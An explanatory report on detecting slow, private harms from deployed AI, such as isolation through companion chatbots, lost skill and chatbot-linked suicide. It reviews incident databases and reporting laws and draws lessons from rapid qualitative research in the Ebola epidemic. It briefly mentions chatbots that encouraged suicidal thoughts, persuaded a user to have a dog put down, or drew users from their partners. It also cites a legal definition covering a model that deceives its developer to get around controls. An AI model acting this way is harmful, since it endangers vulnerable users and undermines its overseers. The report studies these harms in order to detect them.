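# Detecting experiential harms from deployed AI with rapid qualitative methods

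## Experiential harms and why incident records miss them

Rapid qualitative methods are ways of interviewing people, watching them in their own surroundings and collecting their comments fast enough to inform a decision, usually within days or a few months. Health agencies use them in outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola, where case counts measure how many people are sick but don't explain why families avoid a treatment centre. Companies that release AI systems to the public have a similar gap in their institutional metrics, the figures an organisation already collects, such as complaints, crashes, test scores or the share of users who return. Some damage doesn't change these figures, and some even improves them, since a person who has given up friends for a chatbot is counted as a returning user.

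An experiential harm is a setback in a person's life, relationships, trust or sense of self that others learn about mainly from people's own accounts and that no institution routinely counts. Defining harm as a setback is close to common usage. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) treat AI harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group that the design, deployment or use of an AI system causes. The rest of the definition concerns evidence, so a harm stops being experiential once an institution starts to count it routinely, even though it is just as severe.

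### Three test cases

A woman might talk every evening with a companion chatbot, a program built to act as a friend or lover, and over half a year stop telling her partner about her days. No hospital, court or employer would have anything to record. She or her partner might describe the change, but they may disagree about whether the chatbot drew her away or she turned to it because the couple already talked little. The case meets every part of the definition of experiential harm. It also shows that personal accounts can establish that someone's life changed without establishing why.

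The case of a hospital pharmacist who checks prescriptions with an AI tool is harder to classify. After a year of accepting the tool's warnings, the pharmacist catches fewer dangerous drug combinations unaided and has not noticed. Field researchers have described a similar loss of skill in radiotherapy. Read strictly, the definition excludes this case, because a loss that nobody has noticed won't appear in anyone's account. The loss is also measurable, since an afternoon's test without the tool would reveal it. But if the hospital never runs that test, the first evidence will probably be a remark from a colleague, or from the pharmacist on a day when the software is down. It seems right to include the case, though interviews will detect this harm late and watching people work may detect it sooner.

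The third case is a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Governments record suicides, so the central harm is not experiential. But the chatbot does not appear on the death certificate. Its role, and the isolation that came before the death, are known from relatives, stored messages and lawsuits, and only this part of the case is experiential.

Harm also differs from risk. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, define harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, and risk as the magnitude and likelihood of harm. An illustrator who expects to lose commissions to an image generator next year is describing a risk, but if she has stopped sleeping over it, she is also describing a harm, even if she never loses a commission. Researchers do not always keep the two separate. When a news report left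 the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. In one report, a chatbot had convinced a user to have a dog put down, and they assumed the decision was a mistake that significantly harmed the owner. That is defensible in a catalogue of possible harms, but not in a finding about what happened to a particular person.

Ordinary annoyance is not an experiential harm. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for a shop spoils an errand but changes nothing else. A useful test is whether the experience changes whom the person talks to, what they can still do, or whom they believe. The boundary is blurred, because small annoyances repeated every day can lead someone to distrust a whole service.

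### How the incident databases fill up

An incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system contributes to harm. Most research on incidents draws on two public collections, and both depend on news coverage.

The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020 on the model of aviation safety records, relies on volunteers to submit articles they have read about AI failures. Human editors decide whether each article describes a discrete incident and attach later articles to the same entry. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors send in whatever they happen to read, according to correspondence with the database's staff.

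The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor compiles its records automatically from news coverage. A commercial news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there. These counts may be too high because the software processes news in rolling four-day windows, so an article that appears a week later can be counted as a separate event. Some stories about general trends are also counted, although they don't describe a specific event.

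Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter either database. The harm must occur and be detectable, someone must recognise the AI system's part in it, a record must be made and survive, the record must reach a person willing to report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The case of the woman who withdraws from her partner is likely to fail at every filter. Her change has no specific date, and she may blame it on work. If she tells anyone, it will be a friend or a therapist, who will not report it to a newspaper.

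A harm must pass all six filters to be recorded, so the combined skew is worse than any single filter suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers and independent filters, that a fatal crash has a 90 per cent chance of passing each one. It would then reach the database about 53 per cent of the time. A harm with a 50 per cent chance at each filter would reach it about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the crash would be some 34 times more likely to be recorded. Most slow and private harms surely face worse than even odds at each filter. Mengesha and colleagues rate inclusion as most likely for acute, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to vocal English-speaking victims, and least likely for harm that is slow, diffuse and hard to attribute.

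### What researchers found inside them

Work is a good place to look for slow harm, and Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both collections for it. A search of the OECD monitor for United States incidents that affected workers between January 2023 and August 2024 found 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports. The monitor labelled 35 per cent of these incidents "future threat", compared with 25 per cent across the whole database. Among incidents affecting arts and entertainment workers, the share was 70 per cent. Ledford suspects that the news over-represents this sector because the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage, regardless of how exposed other trades are to AI.

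The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents with seven keywords, got matches in about 126, read them and kept 57 in which AI had already contributed to harms or risks for workers. The keywords performed unevenly. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did. Ledford's labels for the risks in the 57 incidents include fatigue, physical injury and psychological harm. They do not include loss of skill, the harm in the pharmacist's case, although Ledford names deskilling at the outset as something policymakers want to prevent.

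The choice of database can also bias conclusions about who is harmed. Li and colleagues read 499 generative-AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, and found that most of them harmed people who had not used the system. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 occurrences. The malicious uses that led to psychological harm were largely pornographic fakes of real people. These harms are grave, and they also tend to produce police reports and news coverage. Li and colleagues point out that both sources define an incident as a single event (AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden"), so harms that accumulate are unlikely to appear. They list dulled critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation among the harms that may fall largely on users. The finding that harm falls mostly on non-users is therefore solid for reported incidents but quite uncertain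 for AI use in general.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, reach a similar judgement from 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The articles are almost exclusively in English and lean towards the surprising and the controversial. Among the 174 incidents in which a large technology company both built and ran the system and users were harmed, 41 were Tesla crashes. The number of articles per incident is a poor measure of public interest because it partly reflects how long a submitter kept searching. One prolific contributor described searching until new articles added nothing or time ran out. They conclude that the database gives a poor picture of AI harms overall but is a rather good record of how institutions react to the harms that become public.

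The gap between recorded incidents and the estimated number of cases can be wide even for suicide, where the worst outcome is a matter of public record. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for United States conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. After they removed duplicates and general trend stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Using figures OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, they separately estimated roughly 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The two counts differ in scope, since the monitor mostly holds deaths and lawsuits while the estimate covers bad replies, most of which presumably led to no injury. The estimate also extrapolates from one company's data to the whole industry, and its rise could reflect wider use rather than a more harmful product.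 Still, a tenfold error would not close a gap of six orders of magnitude. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data instead of incident reports.

### What developers must report by law

Mandatory reporting could in principle fix incident records' dependence on news coverage, because developers would have to disclose incidents that no journalist had found. Existing laws require this only for a narrow set of outcomes.

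The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On 26 September 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance to clarify the term, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to notify the national authority once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

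The legal category "high-risk" includes systems for hiring, education, credit, biometrics and law enforcement. Companionship is not on the list, so Article 73 would not normally cover a companion chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues explain that Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A suicide linked to a chatbot that runs on one of those models could be reported under that article. Both articles are separate from the Act's duties to monitor systems after release.

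The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. Article 73 is not among the exceptions in the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is far from clear what a provider would have to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

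California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, with death or bodily injury as the result;
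- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also file reports, but only about the same four kinds of incident.

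New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026). The amended bill from the New York State Senate repeats California's definition almost word for word. The main difference for reporting is the deadline, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe so.

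A single death can qualify as an incident under both state laws, but only if the developer lost control of the model or someone broke into its weights. A suicide after ordinary conversation with a chatbot that worked as released meets neither condition. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a "child safety incident", which comes closer to covering some chatbot cases, but it too requires death or bodily injury to a minor.

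Rules for companion chatbots come closest to covering psychological harm. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content that promotes suicide or self-harm. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. California's new metric will count how often a program displayed a helpline, but not what happened to the people who saw it.

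| Case | News-based databases | EU "serious incident" | California and New York "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from a partner | The OECD wording could admit it; the news rarely carries it | No, unless serious harm to health follows | No |
| Pharmacist's fading skill | No single event to report | At most a patient's later injury, as an indirect result | No |
| Chatbot-linked suicide | Yes, if the press connects the two | Death qualifies, but only for high-risk systems or systemic-risk models | No, without loss of control or a breach of the weights |

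The databases and the laws thus miss the first two cases for different reasons. The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "circumstance or series of events", which is broad enough to cover a slow estrangement, but the databases miss such cases because too few reports reach them. The legal definitions exclude such cases, so better reporting would not help.

### How accounts become evidence

Researchers therefore have to ask people about these harms, and the social sciences have established methods for doing so. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer brings a list of topics but can follow up on whatever the person raises. The woman with the chatbot, for example, might be asked about her evenings and start talking about her partner. In a focus group, a few people talk with one another. This is good at bringing out shared habits and open disagreement, but poor for anything a person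 would not say in front of strangers. In observation, the researcher watches people in their own setting. This offers the best chance of detecting a case like the pharmacist's, because the pharmacist is not aware of anything to report.

Researchers then code the resulting pages of notes and transcripts, which means labelling pieces of text by meaning, using a list of defined labels called a codebook. One label might be "stopped confiding in partner". A theme is a broader pattern across many labelled passages, such as users telling the chatbot the troubles they used to share at home. Li and colleagues used coding to study incident reports. They built a first codebook from two earlier lists of harms. Two of them practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, then each coded the rest alone before they met to settle every disagreement. They also had to add a new label for magazines and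 other outlets swamped by machine-written submissions.

Coder agreement is how far independent coders give the same text the same label, beyond what chance would produce. The last condition matters more than it may seem. If two coders each apply a label to a random tenth of all passages, they will agree on 82 per cent of them, mostly by both leaving the label off. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

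$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With chance at 82 per cent, an observed 93 per cent gives a kappa of only about 0.61. Xiao and colleagues, who coded what companies and governments did after AI incidents, report 93 per cent reliability between coders for actions. Without the chance level, a reader cannot tell how strong that is. High agreement would in any case show only that the coders read the text alike, and the text could still be wrong.

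Researchers can stop collecting data at saturation, the point at which further interviews or documents yield few or no new themes. Xiao and colleagues checked for it by coding 20 more incidents after their first 200, and found no new type of action. This suggests that they had captured the types of action recorded in the AIAAIC repository, the source of all 220 incidents, but the check can't reveal types that the news never covers. Similarly, fifty interviews with contented users would miss the people who have left.

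The usual remedy is triangulation, which means checking a finding against sources or methods with different weaknesses. For the pharmacist, this might combine an interview, a morning of observation and the hospital's record of dispensing errors. For the couple, it might mean interviewing each partner separately and, if the woman agrees, checking the dates and lengths of her chatbot sessions. Agreement among such sources is stronger evidence than agreement among three news articles based on the same press release.

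## Rapid qualitative assessment in outbreaks and what it found

Health researchers have been collecting qualitative evidence quickly for about forty years, and epidemics have been the hardest test of their methods. These methods began in rural development research. In the late 1970s, Robert Chambers and other development researchers in Britain were unhappy with the two usual ways of finding out what villagers needed. Questionnaire surveys took so long that officials had often decided what to do before the results arrived, and visiting experts rarely got far from the main road. The alternative was rapid rural appraisal, in which a small team with mixed training spent days or weeks in an area, walking through it with residents, drawing maps with them and interviewing them informally.

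Health researchers took up rapid qualitative methods in the 1980s. In 1987, Susan Scrimshaw and Elena Hurtado published a field guide to "rapid assessment procedures", which were meant to let local researchers learn within weeks how families dealt with illness and what they thought of the nearest clinic. Rapid ethnographic assessment is a related method that relies more on observation.

Rapid qualitative methods now go by many names, and *Carrying Out Rapid Qualitative Research During a Pandemic* (Vindrola-Padros, Chisnall and colleagues, 2020) lists at least half a dozen. It cites a definition that covers most of them: the study takes weeks or months, it tends to involve the people it is about, it compares results from several methods, and the team analyses data while still collecting it, so that early findings change later questions. Researchers disagree on what counts as rapid. Some say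 four to eight weeks, some say 90 days, and others accept anything from a few days to six months.

### One assessment from start to finish

Published outbreak studies often say little about procedure. One of the clearest step-by-step accounts concerns a slower disease, river blindness, which is spread by blackflies. Benin controls it by offering a drug once a year to everyone in the affected areas. Means, Sambiéni and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid ethnography and participatory techniques increase onchocerciasis mass drug administration treatment coverage*, started from the health ministry's need to decide what to change before the next distribution so that more people would take the drug. With the ministry, they chose two communes, or districts, that were similar in character and had similar records. Bembèrèkè would get the changes, with Kandi as the comparison.

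A local social scientist led the fieldwork with two supervisors. The fieldworkers were three women and three men from the area who spoke its languages and had some university training in social science. They practised for two weeks with mock interviews and mock analysis. Then they worked in pairs for three weeks in each commune, with about 14 days in the field and four days of group analysis in between.

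Local leaders spent the first two days drawing maps of where people lived, worked and gathered. The pairs walked routes taken from these maps and talked to people on the way. They interviewed health workers and leaders, held informal group discussions, and looked for both people who had taken the drug and people who had not. They also asked hundreds of residents two survey questions and asked some to explain their answers. Supervisors logged the age and gender of everyone the team met, so that each evening they could see which groups the team was missing and correct this the next day.

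Once a week the whole team stopped to analyse its notes. Each fieldworker reviewed their own, then compared them with a partner's, then with the group's. They coded summaries of the notes and used the results to set the next week's questions. The first week covered what people thought of the disease and the drug, the second why they did or didn't take part, and the third what the ministry could do differently.

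Other teams debrief more often. In *Identifying and characterizing high-risk populations in pilot malaria elimination districts in Madagascar*, the interviewer and note-taker debriefed after every interview, filling in a template with whatever mattered most to the programme instead of transcribing and coding. The next step is usually a matrix. In *Development and application of a qualitative rapid analysis framework*, a primary care paper, the researchers gave each participant a row and each theme a column, then filled the cells from their interview summaries. Each column shows how many people raised a problem, and each row keeps one person's story together. If the Benin team had used a matrix, one row might have held the man whose wife was always at home and had never seen a drug distributor.

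In an outbreak, the summary may be even simpler. Vindrola-Padros and colleagues use a "RAP sheet", a running record of the main findings that they can share while interviews continue. *Rapid Qualitative Approaches in Pandemic Research*, a 2026 protocol for research on mpox in four countries, has separate sheets for each site and method. The protocol includes slower coding afterwards, so the sheets provide only a first reading.

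In Benin, the team found that most residents knew about river blindness and wanted the drug, but in many neighbourhoods the distributors had never come. One resident described distributors sitting under a shelter and calling out to passers-by. Planners used old treatment registers to estimate how many tablets to send, so a neighbourhood missed in one round could be left out of the next as well. The team also found an objection to how the dose was measured, which few questionnaires would have asked about. The dose depends on height, and many people thought it wrong for a young adult to measure an elder, because measuring sticks are used to size a corpse for its grave.

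The researchers invited officials, health workers, local leaders and residents to a two-day meeting to turn the findings into recommendations. The 34 people who came heard the results, proposed remedies and voted on them, settling on five: better leaflets for distributors, training with role play, closer supervision, new radio and town-crier messages, and briefings for local leaders. Distributors began chalking the doorposts of houses they had visited so that supervisors could see which they had missed. After the distribution, the researchers presented the outcome to the ministry and its partners. Health researchers call reporting back to the people studied "restitution", and ideally it reaches the villages too. In this case, six community members had taken part in the earlier meeting.

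Official registers recorded 87 per cent coverage in both communes. The researchers' survey of 14,575 people found coverage of 77 per cent among eligible residents in Bembèrèkè and 55 per cent in Kandi. An official who relied on the registers would have missed both the problem in Kandi and the benefit in Bembèrèkè.

How much the changes helped is less clear. Means and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.4 percentage points relative to Kandi, but they report before-and-after percentages that imply about 19 and don't explain the difference. Because the study compared only two communes, a local event could also account for part of the gain. More importantly, the team did its fieldwork in both communes, while the ministry made the changes in only one. The comparison therefore tests the five remedies, but it can't show whether officials would have thought of them without the 389 hours of fieldwork.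 The officials liked the approach but doubted that it was worth the cost.

### What two reviews found

Dong, Abramowitz and colleagues (2023), in *A rapid qualitative methods assessment and reporting tool for epidemic response*, reviewed how researchers use rapid qualitative methods in epidemics. Working for a World Health Organization (WHO) group on COVID-19, they searched in five languages and kept 126 of 8,405 documents. Two-thirds of these were about COVID-19 and a tenth were about Ebola. By their count, 88 per cent of the studies took between several days and four months, and 52 of them finished within a month.

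Much of what researchers publish as rapid qualitative work in epidemics is a short round of interviews. Three-quarters of the studies interviewed key informants, people chosen for what they know. Focus groups appeared in 19 per cent, online methods in 14 per cent and ethnographic research in 12 per cent. Rapid studies should ideally compare findings from several methods, but 57 per cent used only one. They should also analyse data during collection, which only one source explicitly set out to do.

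Dong and colleagues identified ten ways in which researchers saved time:

- using large teams with several experienced researchers;
- interviewing professionals and officials;
- following a standard protocol;
- narrowing the technique, for example to "mini" focus groups;
- asking communities to help with participation;
- recruiting through social media;
- interviewing by telephone, messaging app or email;
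- combining interviews with quantitative methods;
- reusing existing data;
- typing notes straight into shared forms or spreadsheets.

Some of these short cuts cost money but barely change the findings. For example, a larger team with a shared form can cover the same ground sooner. Recruiting or interviewing online changes who takes part, since it favours people with a good internet connection. Interviewing professionals probably changes the findings most. Hospital staff and aid workers are easy to find, used to meetings and able to describe many cases in an hour. A nurse can explain that patients arrive too late, but she may not know that one family kept a grandmother at home because they had never got an uncle's body back, and she never meets the families who stay away altogether. Most of the Chinese-language studies in the review were small sets of interviews in health care settings, carried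 out by health workers. That approach suits a study of how nurses are coping, but not one that relies on nurses to describe what patients experience. The same short cut would be tempting with AI. A company could interview its support staff or a few therapists within a week without hearing from a woman who has stopped talking to her partner.

The review also found that 81 studies, or 64 per cent, reported no ethics approval or indicated that they had not sought it. Some had a reason, such as a funder's rules or reliance on public material. No source discussed a faster ethics review, although ordinary approval can take weeks or months. Only 17 per cent of studies published details such as their question guides. Without the questions, a reader can't tell whether people raised a grievance themselves or agreed with one the interviewer suggested. Eight per cent discussed how they trained their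 fieldworkers, and a third reported restitution. Many studies aimed to change a service, and a few clearly did. In Senegal, the health ministry and the Red Cross adopted recommendations from a study of volunteers who followed up the contacts of Ebola patients. But no study used a quantitative design to establish its impact.

In response, Dong and colleagues wrote a 13-point tool for planning, reporting and judging such work. Nine points concern design: the time frame, training, use with other populations, use in poor settings, community engagement, resources, ethics approval, attention to vulnerable people and the choice of tools. Two more cover whether the team analysed data while still collecting it, and whom it recruited and how. The last two are restitution and impact. The tool sets no pass mark, so it is mainly useful for showing what a study left out. Dong and colleagues could not judge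 whether the shortcuts had made the research less rigorous. Most direct comparisons of fast and slow analysis come from ordinary health services.

The review by Dong and colleagues extends a 2017 systematic review of English-language work, which found only 22 articles. Those studies lasted between four days and a month, and the researchers complained of poor data, small samples and too little time to check facts against other sources. The increase to 126 articles is mostly due to COVID-19 and the wider search in five languages, so it is weak evidence that research habits changed before the pandemic. Dong and colleagues tried to reuse the earlier search terms but could not reproduce the results, partly because the databases differed. The two reviews' findings are still consistent, since researchers in the first lacked time to cross-check and most in the second used only one method.

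### Why families hid patients and turned teams away

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016 infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. *Understanding Social Resistance to the Ebola Response in the Forest Region* (Fairhead, 2016) reports that case records began to show that 60 per cent or more of infections could come from caring for the sick or taking part in funeral rites. Isolating patients in treatment centres and having trained teams bury the dead seemed the obvious remedy.

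Many people refused the Ebola response. In June and July 2014, 26 villages in Guinea's Guéckédou prefecture cut bridges and felled trees to keep vehicles out. In September, villagers in Womey killed eight members of a visiting delegation.

Some of the reasons for refusing were sensible. People feared catching Ebola in an ambulance or a crowded ward, and they had heard that the disease had no cure. In *The human factor* (2015), an interview by Fiona Fleck, the anthropologist Cheikh Niang says that people in eastern Sierra Leone saw the treatment units as certain death. Niang also noticed that the chlorine buckets for handwashing were in places men controlled. Women did most of the nursing and so were at greater risk, but nobody had asked them where to put the buckets.

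Fairhead, who had lived in a Kissi-speaking village in the region in the 1990s, traces the resistance to the disruption of older arrangements. Guinean hospitals had long let relatives cook for the patient, do the washing, receive visitors and take the body home for burial. Families and hospitals could disagree entirely about what causes illness because neither had to give up anything essential. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) put up the first treatment centre in Macenta within days, to a standard design that made little provision for visitors. Staff either kept the bodies or returned them unwashed in zipped bags. A crowd attacked the centre within a week. Fairhead argues that Ebola also upset people's uneasy relations with the state, mining companies and suspected sorcerers, so better visiting rules alone would not have ended the resistance.

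Funerals also settled practical matters. *Social Pathways for Ebola Virus Disease in Rural Sierra Leone* reports that a husband who had not finished his marriage payments when his wife died had to settle them with her family before he could bury her. If he didn't, her relatives could take charge of the burial and claim the children. Among 79 marriages in three villages, 62 per cent of the wives came from another village, and only 16 per cent of those marriages were fully paid for. Families also feared that without funerals they would lose orderly access to land for growing rice. When a burial team took a body away, it could remain unsettled who would raise the children, and counts of cases or burials would not show this.

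An early field team, which included Roland Suluku of Njala University and the anthropologist Paul Richards, visited about 25 villages in Sierra Leone to ask how the control measures were affecting people. SAPIENS's *Can Social Scientists Help Control Epidemics?* reports that villagers repeatedly told them that teams took bodies away without saying where they would be buried, and that relatives could not witness the burial. Suluku came back convinced that the epidemic would slow only if families could be present. The article gives no counts, so we can't tell how common the complaint was, but it came up in enough villages that it was hard to dismiss as one family's grievance.

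Responders in Guéckédou had also been talking to the wrong people, "community leaders" who had volunteered or who held an official post. Julienne Anoko, an anthropologist working for WHO, spent three days asking residents whom they would trust to speak for them. Wilkinson, Parker and colleagues (2017) report in *Engaging ‘communities’* that her list and the responders' list had no names in common. Hers included hunters, birth attendants, young people and the heads of sacred forests. A workshop then brought people from her list together with responders, about 150 in all, and resistance eased.

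### A burial in Guinea

Anoko also worked on the best-documented case. Early in the epidemic, a pregnant woman died in a Kissi community, and doctors suspected Ebola. District medical authorities wanted to put her body in a bag at the hospital and take it straight to a secure cemetery. Her family and village insisted that someone first remove the foetus and bury it separately, which would have exposed the surgeon to highly infectious blood. When the authorities forbade the operation, the family refused to list her contacts, so tracing stopped.

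SSHAP's *Balancing Burial Rituals with Public Health Demands* (2020), a case study by Anoko and Doug Henry, describes Anoko's three-day rapid ethnographic assessment. She interviewed elders, midwives, healers, the chiefs of the sacred forest and national authorities, among others. They explained that if the woman was given a safe burial with the foetus still inside her, her spirit would carry it as a burden for ever. Its arrival would also offend the ancestors, who might then curse the whole village so that more women died in childbirth. The operation to remove the foetus also served to establish whether witchcraft had played a part in the death.

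The community then chose people to meet with Anoko. She asked them what their elders had done when a proper burial was impossible, rather than arguing for the medical rule. They remembered *Wolilé*, a ritual of appeasement for unexplained deaths. Anoko told National Geographic (2015) that she eventually found a very old man who had inherited the ritual from his grandfather.

The widower had to give permission because he had made the marriage payment. He and the elders took the proposal to the family. The village accepted once WHO agreed to pay for the ritualist's journey, an offering to the ancestors at each river he crossed, a goat in place of the usual dog, and cloth, salt, oil and rice. The ceremony took place on the seventh day, and workers in protective suits buried the woman with the foetus still inside her.

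A survey that asked whether villagers would accept a safe burial would have recorded a refusal. The interviews revealed that the operation was one way to meet an obligation to the ancestors, and that there was another. However, the account comes from the mediator herself, and it describes a peaceful burial without measuring any effect on infections. National Geographic called such a solution the exception "until recently" in a region where medical teams and families were often in conflict.

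### What changed, and how late

The quickest documented change came in Sierra Leone. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the health ministry sent observers to follow burial teams and inspect cemeteries in three districts. *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (Nielsen, Kidd and colleagues, 2015) reports that workers loaded unmarked body bags onto trucks together, sometimes put several bodies in one grave and threw used protective clothing on top. Cemetery managers kept families out. In 15 short interviews, relatives and local leaders objected most to the unmarked and shared graves. They preferred burials in the community, where they could dig the grave themselves and watch.

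The observers also found errors in the count. Two teams collected 12 bodies in one day, and five of those deaths never entered the official record because a local leader had told the team about them directly. In the capital's two districts, workers had taken an Ebola swab from only three of 22 bodies. These numbers are small, but an analyst working from the records alone would have struggled to see the problem.

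On 1 October, only a month after the observations, the government issued a national procedure for "safe, dignified medical burials" that drew on these findings. Later changes let families supply clothes for the dead, watch from a safe distance and bring an imam or minister. The interviews are open to criticism because they took place near the homes of the dead while burial teams were removing the bodies, and relatives may have felt unable to refuse or to speak freely. Nielsen and colleagues say only that the changes might have made burials safer and more acceptable, and that an evaluation was still to come.

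According to one analysis mentioned in SAPIENS, the Red Cross burial programme prevented as many as 10,000 Ebola cases. Any such estimate depends on how many of the dead were infectious. Anthrologica, which assessed these burials, noted that not every body the teams collected met the definition of an Ebola case.

The Ebola Response Anthropology Platform was the main attempt to get such knowledge to responders quickly. Anthropologists from British universities and Njala University set it up in 2014, starting with an email list. According to Elrha's *Ebola Response Anthropology Platform*, the website opened that October and the network produced more than 35 briefings and guidelines. One draft from that month, Fairhead's *The significance of death, funerals and the after-life in Ebola-hit Sierra Leone* (2014), set out several ways to understand the resistance and what each would imply for responders.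 In its first year the site had 11,464 users and 1,828 downloads of briefings, but these figures don't measure whether readers acted on them.

*Ebola 2013-16*, published by the platform's funder, Wellcome, makes larger claims. It credits information gathered through the platform with ending the ban on traditional funerals, and says the replacement policy was modelled on the work of a chief in Kailahun district. The chief had organised local burials by a team in protective equipment and, by this account, rid his chiefdom of Ebola before any other in the country. But Sierra Leone issued its national burial procedure on 1 October, after the ministry's own assessment with CDC, and the platform's website opened only that month. The platform's members were already advising WHO and may well have influenced later guidance, but they were probably one of several sources of similar advice.

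Other findings had little effect or arrived too late. From August 2014 every burial required a trained team, and villagers repeatedly offered volunteers to be trained. International responders ignored or rejected these offers, according to *Rural populations exposed to Ebola Virus Disease respond positively*. Families could not attend burials, even at a distance, until November. Richards and the social scientist Esther Mokuwa warned that people would nurse relatives at home whatever the rules, and urged responders to teach them to do it more safely. Aid organisations long resisted because they feared that home care would spread the virus, but several agencies eventually wrote instructions for it.

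Small care centres close to villages were a response to complaints that treatment was far away and frightening. Britain paid for at least 54 of them in Sierra Leone. Many opened after cases had begun to fall, so they rarely admitted an Ebola patient. Wilkinson and colleagues report that people liked the free food and medicine but had little say in the planning, and that villagers often believed chiefs had steered the well-paid jobs to their own followers.

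Part of the delay arose because the response tended to call in social scientists near the peak of the outbreak or after it. Some research could therefore help only with the next epidemic. Gray, Stringer and colleagues (2018) studied control measures in Sierra Leone for MSF, but published their findings, *‘When Ebola enters a home, a family, a community’*, about two years after the epidemic ended. In *Structuring SSH within the Pasteur Network for epidemic response*, Ben Hassine, Bouabid and Mattern (2025) find that health programmes still often bring in the social sciences too late. In the Congo outbreak that began in 2018, responders instead collected people's comments continuously. When to start this research is again an urgent question in 2026, with an outbreak in Congo and Uganda of a strain that has no approved vaccine.

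### Shallow work and the charge of securing compliance

Critics of rapid assessment say that a few days of conversation produce a caricature. Wilkinson and colleagues give an example from Freetown in February 2015, after a father had put his daughter's body down a latrine instead of reporting her death. About 25 people, many of them international staff, gathered for a "community meeting". Speakers denounced the man, who was already in jail, and called for higher fines. Nobody discussed why he had done it, so the organisers did not learn what they needed to know, even though the meeting would have looked like consultation in a report.

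That is a good argument against public meetings, where a person with an unpopular reason keeps quiet, but a weaker one against private interviews by people who know the language. Anoko found the right leaders in three days because she asked many people a narrow question. But the criticism holds for the broader explanations. Fairhead could see what the treatment centres had disrupted because he had spent long periods in the region over two decades, and Mokuwa knew how people felt about sending relatives away because she had grown up in Sierra Leone. Rapid work in West Africa relied heavily on earlier, slower work. A team without such knowledge might have recorded the anger accurately but misread its cause.

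The other charge is that anthropologists are used to make people obey. *Linking humans, their animals, and the environment again* says one of their main tasks in emergencies is to make health measures "understandable and acceptable to local communities". *The 2014–2015 Ebola outbreak in West Africa* recounts how responders sent an anthropologist to Guinea in April 2014, amid rumours that MSF was killing people, and how the work there used community leaders to "sensitise the population". The measures were not open to discussion. Wilkinson and colleagues object that when officials talk of "participation", they often mean getting people to consent to an existing plan.

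Anthropologists reply that they have worked to change the terms. *Challenges to Ebola preparedness during an ongoing outbreak* credits them with challenging words such as "resistance" and "compliance", which treat refusal as a defect in the person who refuses. They can also cite cases where the institution gave way, as with home care and the rule against attending burials. The burial in Guinea was a partial concession. WHO paid for a ritual it would not have thought of, but the family never got the operation they had asked for, which the authorities had ruled out before the first interview. A reasonable test is whether the findings could have changed the measure itself or only its presentation. By the same test, an AI company's interviews with unhappy users are closer to marketing than to detecting harm if they can only lead to a friendlier explanation of the product.

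### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

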